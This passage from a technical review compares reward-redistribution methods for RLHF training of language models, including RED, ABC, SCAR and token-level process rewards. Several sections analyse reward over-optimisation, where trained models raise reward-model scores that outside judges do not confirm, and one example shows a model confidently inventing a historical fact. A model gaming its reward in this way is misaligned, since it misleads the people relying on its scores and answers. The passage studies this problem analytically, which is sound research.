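In the last row, the model finished below its starting point on both benchmarks and wrote answers less than half as long. Yin and colleagues conclude that segment rewards need a reward model trained on segments.

The paper's algorithm uses each segment's normalised score directly as the reward, without subtracting the previous one. The paper doesn't specify the reward for this run, but it was probably the prefix scores themselves, whereas RED uses the differences between consecutive scores.

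Using prefix scores as rewards changes the objective. Suppose that after normalisation, finished responses average 0 and the reward model gives −1 to anything unfinished. A response with five segments then receives a total of −4, and one with twenty segments receives −19. PPO would learn to stop as early as possible, which fits the fall in response length to 691 characters. If the rewards are instead the differences between successive prefix scores, the intermediate scores cancel, and both responses receive the same total apart from the prompt-only offset.

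The two papers are therefore compatible. An ordinary reward model can score unfinished text very inaccurately and the total reward will still be correct, as long as the trainer rewards each token by the change in score it produces. Running Yin and colleagues' setup with these differences as rewards would test this directly.

The same paper's other results show that finer rewards are not always better. Token rewards matched the terminal reward on AlpacaEval 2.0 but fell four points behind it on Arena-Hard. On two other base models, both token and segment rewards beat the terminal reward on both benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, for instance, the Arena-Hard results were 18.7% for the terminal reward, 26.0% for token rewards and 30.4% for segment rewards.

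Giving PPO the average of the segment reward model's scores as a single reward at the end produced almost the same result as using an ordinary reward model, so the segment model doesn't seem to score whole responses any better. Its advantage appeared only when PPO received a separate reward for each segment. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the single reward is an average over segments, while the separate rewards add up to a sum that depends on length.

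### What the noise test can detect

RED still outperformed the terminal reward when Li and colleagues added random noise to its shares and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. Part of this tolerance comes from GAE. If the noise in each share has standard deviation $\sigma$, then at $\lambda = 0.95$, the value they used, the noise in a typical advantage has a standard deviation of about $3.2\sigma$, regardless of response length. Only the last few dozen tokens have noisier advantages, because of the adjustment at the last token. At $\lambda = 1$, the standard deviation of the noise would grow along the response and reach $20\sigma$ by token 401.

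The noise also adds no bias, because it is independent of the text. A reward model that scores unfinished text wrongly produces the same error every time, and at $\lambda = 0.95$, restoring the total reward at the last token barely corrects that error when the last token is far away.

A better test of robustness would deliberately introduce such an error by adding a reward bonus for a chosen phrase and subtracting it at the last token. It would then measure how often the trained model uses the phrase.

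The experiments also don't show how much RED gains from crediting the right tokens, because they include no uniform baseline. Randomly shuffling RED's shares within each response would be a similar control, since it would keep the total and the sizes of the shares but remove the link between shares and tokens.

### Scores and outside judges

PPO trains the model to raise the reward model's score, so a higher score shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people would prefer the responses. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. This could happen sooner with a reward split that speeds up training.

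The pairwise loss gives a way to check. A reward model trained with it predicts that people will prefer the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Applying this to the average differences in the experiments gives a rough prediction to compare with the judges' verdicts, counting half of any reported ties as wins:

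| Split against terminal reward | Score difference | Predicted preference | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, dialogue | 0.77 | 68% | 69% |
| SCAR, dialogue | 0.38 | 59% | 56% |
| SCAR, summaries | 2.75 | 94% | 61% |
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA-7B | 2.02 | 88% | 57% |
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA3-8B | 1.66 | 84% | 56% |
| RED, TL;DR, LLaMA-7B | 0.004 | 50% | 54% |
| RED, TL;DR, LLaMA3-8B | 0.10 | 53% | 53% |

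The judges broadly confirm the small gains in score but only a fraction of the large ones. Some shortfall is normal because judges are inconsistent, the formula overstates the prediction when score differences vary from prompt to prompt, and the ABC figure uses training averages. Cao and colleagues also report only wins, although their judge of summaries could declare a tie. Still, a fall from 94% to 61% is large enough to suggest that training with SCAR produced responses that its reward model overrated.

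The Nectar results are more informative because GPT-4 produced that dataset's rankings and also judged the trained models. The reward model was therefore trained to imitate a judge similar to the one whose verdicts later disagreed with its scores.

Over-optimisation isn't specific to splits. With LLaMA-7B on Nectar, the terminal reward raised the average score by 3.3 points, and the reward model preferred its responses to the original model's 91% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them in 33.5% of comparisons and the original's in 31.5%. The next table extends this comparison to the other runs by subtracting losses from wins against the model before PPO:

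| Data and model | Terminal reward: wins minus losses | RED: wins minus losses | RED's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA-7B | 2.0 | 39.0 | 2.02 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3-8B | 12.5 | 13.0 | 1.66 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 5.0 | 0.35 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA-7B | 15.0 | 33.0 | 0.004 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3-8B | 59.5 | 57.0 | 0.10 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 44.0 | 1.05 |

RED clearly helped LLaMA-7B on Nectar, and probably on TL;DR, where the scores were almost identical. With LLaMA3-8B on Nectar, RED led by 1.66 points in score but showed no visible gain. The percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each test used 200 prompts. Each figure in the two judge columns would then have a standard error of five to seven points, so several of the differences between columns could be due to chance.

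Li and colleagues also asked 20 people to choose among responses from the original model, a model trained with the terminal reward and a model trained with RED. On Nectar, participants chose the RED model's responses 42.0% of the time and the terminal-reward model's 23.5%. On TL;DR, the figures were 46.5% and 36.5%. This is the most direct evidence that RED improves quality, but each questionnaire had only ten questions. If everyone answered the same ten, the results depend heavily on which prompts Li and colleagues chose.

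One of the RED paper's examples shows how a response can look better than it is. Asked about the first king of Belgium, the model trained with the terminal reward said that Belgium has no king. The RED model correctly named Leopold I, but falsely said that he led the Allied forces during the Hundred Days' Campaign of 1815. Automatic measures of diversity and coherence were similar for both methods, so RED didn't produce repetitive or broken text, but those measures can't detect invented facts.

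Chan and colleagues found no sign that ABC over-optimised more than the terminal reward, but they say they didn't explore the question fully. The margin of error on their 69% preference, 1.62 points, equals the sampling error from AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so it leaves out variation between training runs. A stronger test would use a second reward model, trained on different preferences, to score checkpoints from throughout training. It would then compare the methods at checkpoints where the original reward model scores them equally.

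### Token rewards for reasoning models

The experiments above date from 2024 and 2025 and used models with at most 8 billion parameters. More recent work often trains reasoning models, which are scored by checking their final answer. These scores can be sparse in a different sense from a reward model's, because most attempts may receive no reward.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested PPO and GRPO on short artificial sequences, with a reward only for a perfect match. As the sequences got longer, the share of PPO's outputs containing a mistake rose from 12% to 91%. GRPO without a KL penalty made mistakes in 67% of sequences of length 7 and learned nothing useful beyond length 8. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward seven steps away keeps 70% of its weight, so decay over distance can't explain these failures. The methods rarely produced a perfect match, so they had little reward to learn from.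 Dividing the reward uniformly or by attention wouldn't help, because every share of a zero reward is zero, and a useful split would need information from another source.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, take that information from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They estimate each token's influence as the change in the step's score when a padding token replaces it. Testing every token separately would be slow, so they approximate all the changes at once from the gradient of the score. If $R_s$ is the score of step $s$ and $w_i$ is token $i$'s fraction of the total influence in that step, the token reward is

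$$R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the token-level part. The method adds this reward to GRPO's advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| Final answer and step scores | 50.6% |
| Final answer, step scores and token weights | 53.8% |

This comparison is more informative than most because it measures two benefits separately. Using an extra reward model added 2.6 points, and dividing its scores among tokens added 3.2 points. On another model, the method averaged 40.7%, compared with 36.0% and 38.4% for two existing token-level methods.

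The token-level gain is surprisingly large given the formula as printed. The fractions $w_i$ add up to 1 within a step, so in a 100-token step they average 0.01. At the paper's setting of $\eta = 0.5$, the average token's reward rises by 0.5%, and a token with a fifth of the total influence gains 10%. Changing $\eta$ between 0.25 and 1 moved accuracy by at most 0.6 points, which suggests that random variation between runs is not large. Yet replacing the padding token with a different placeholder lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points. Wu and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so repeated runs would help show how much the token weights contribute.

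The result also doesn't transfer directly to PPO. GRPO has no critic, and in this setup each token reward affects only its own token's update. In PPO's reward list, the same formula would add $R_s$ once for every token, so the rewards for a 100-token step would total more than 100 times its score, and the model would learn to lengthen steps with positive scores. Using only $w_i R_s$ would keep each step's total at $R_s$. But each $w_i$ depends on the whole step, including later tokens, so the rewards-to-go within a step could again be biased.

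Other recent critic-free methods are closer to redistribution. *RREDCoT* reports a greater improvement than GRPO. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* moves advantage between tokens but keeps each response's total credit the same. When several rewards favour the same tokens, it also caps the amount moved to any one token so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.
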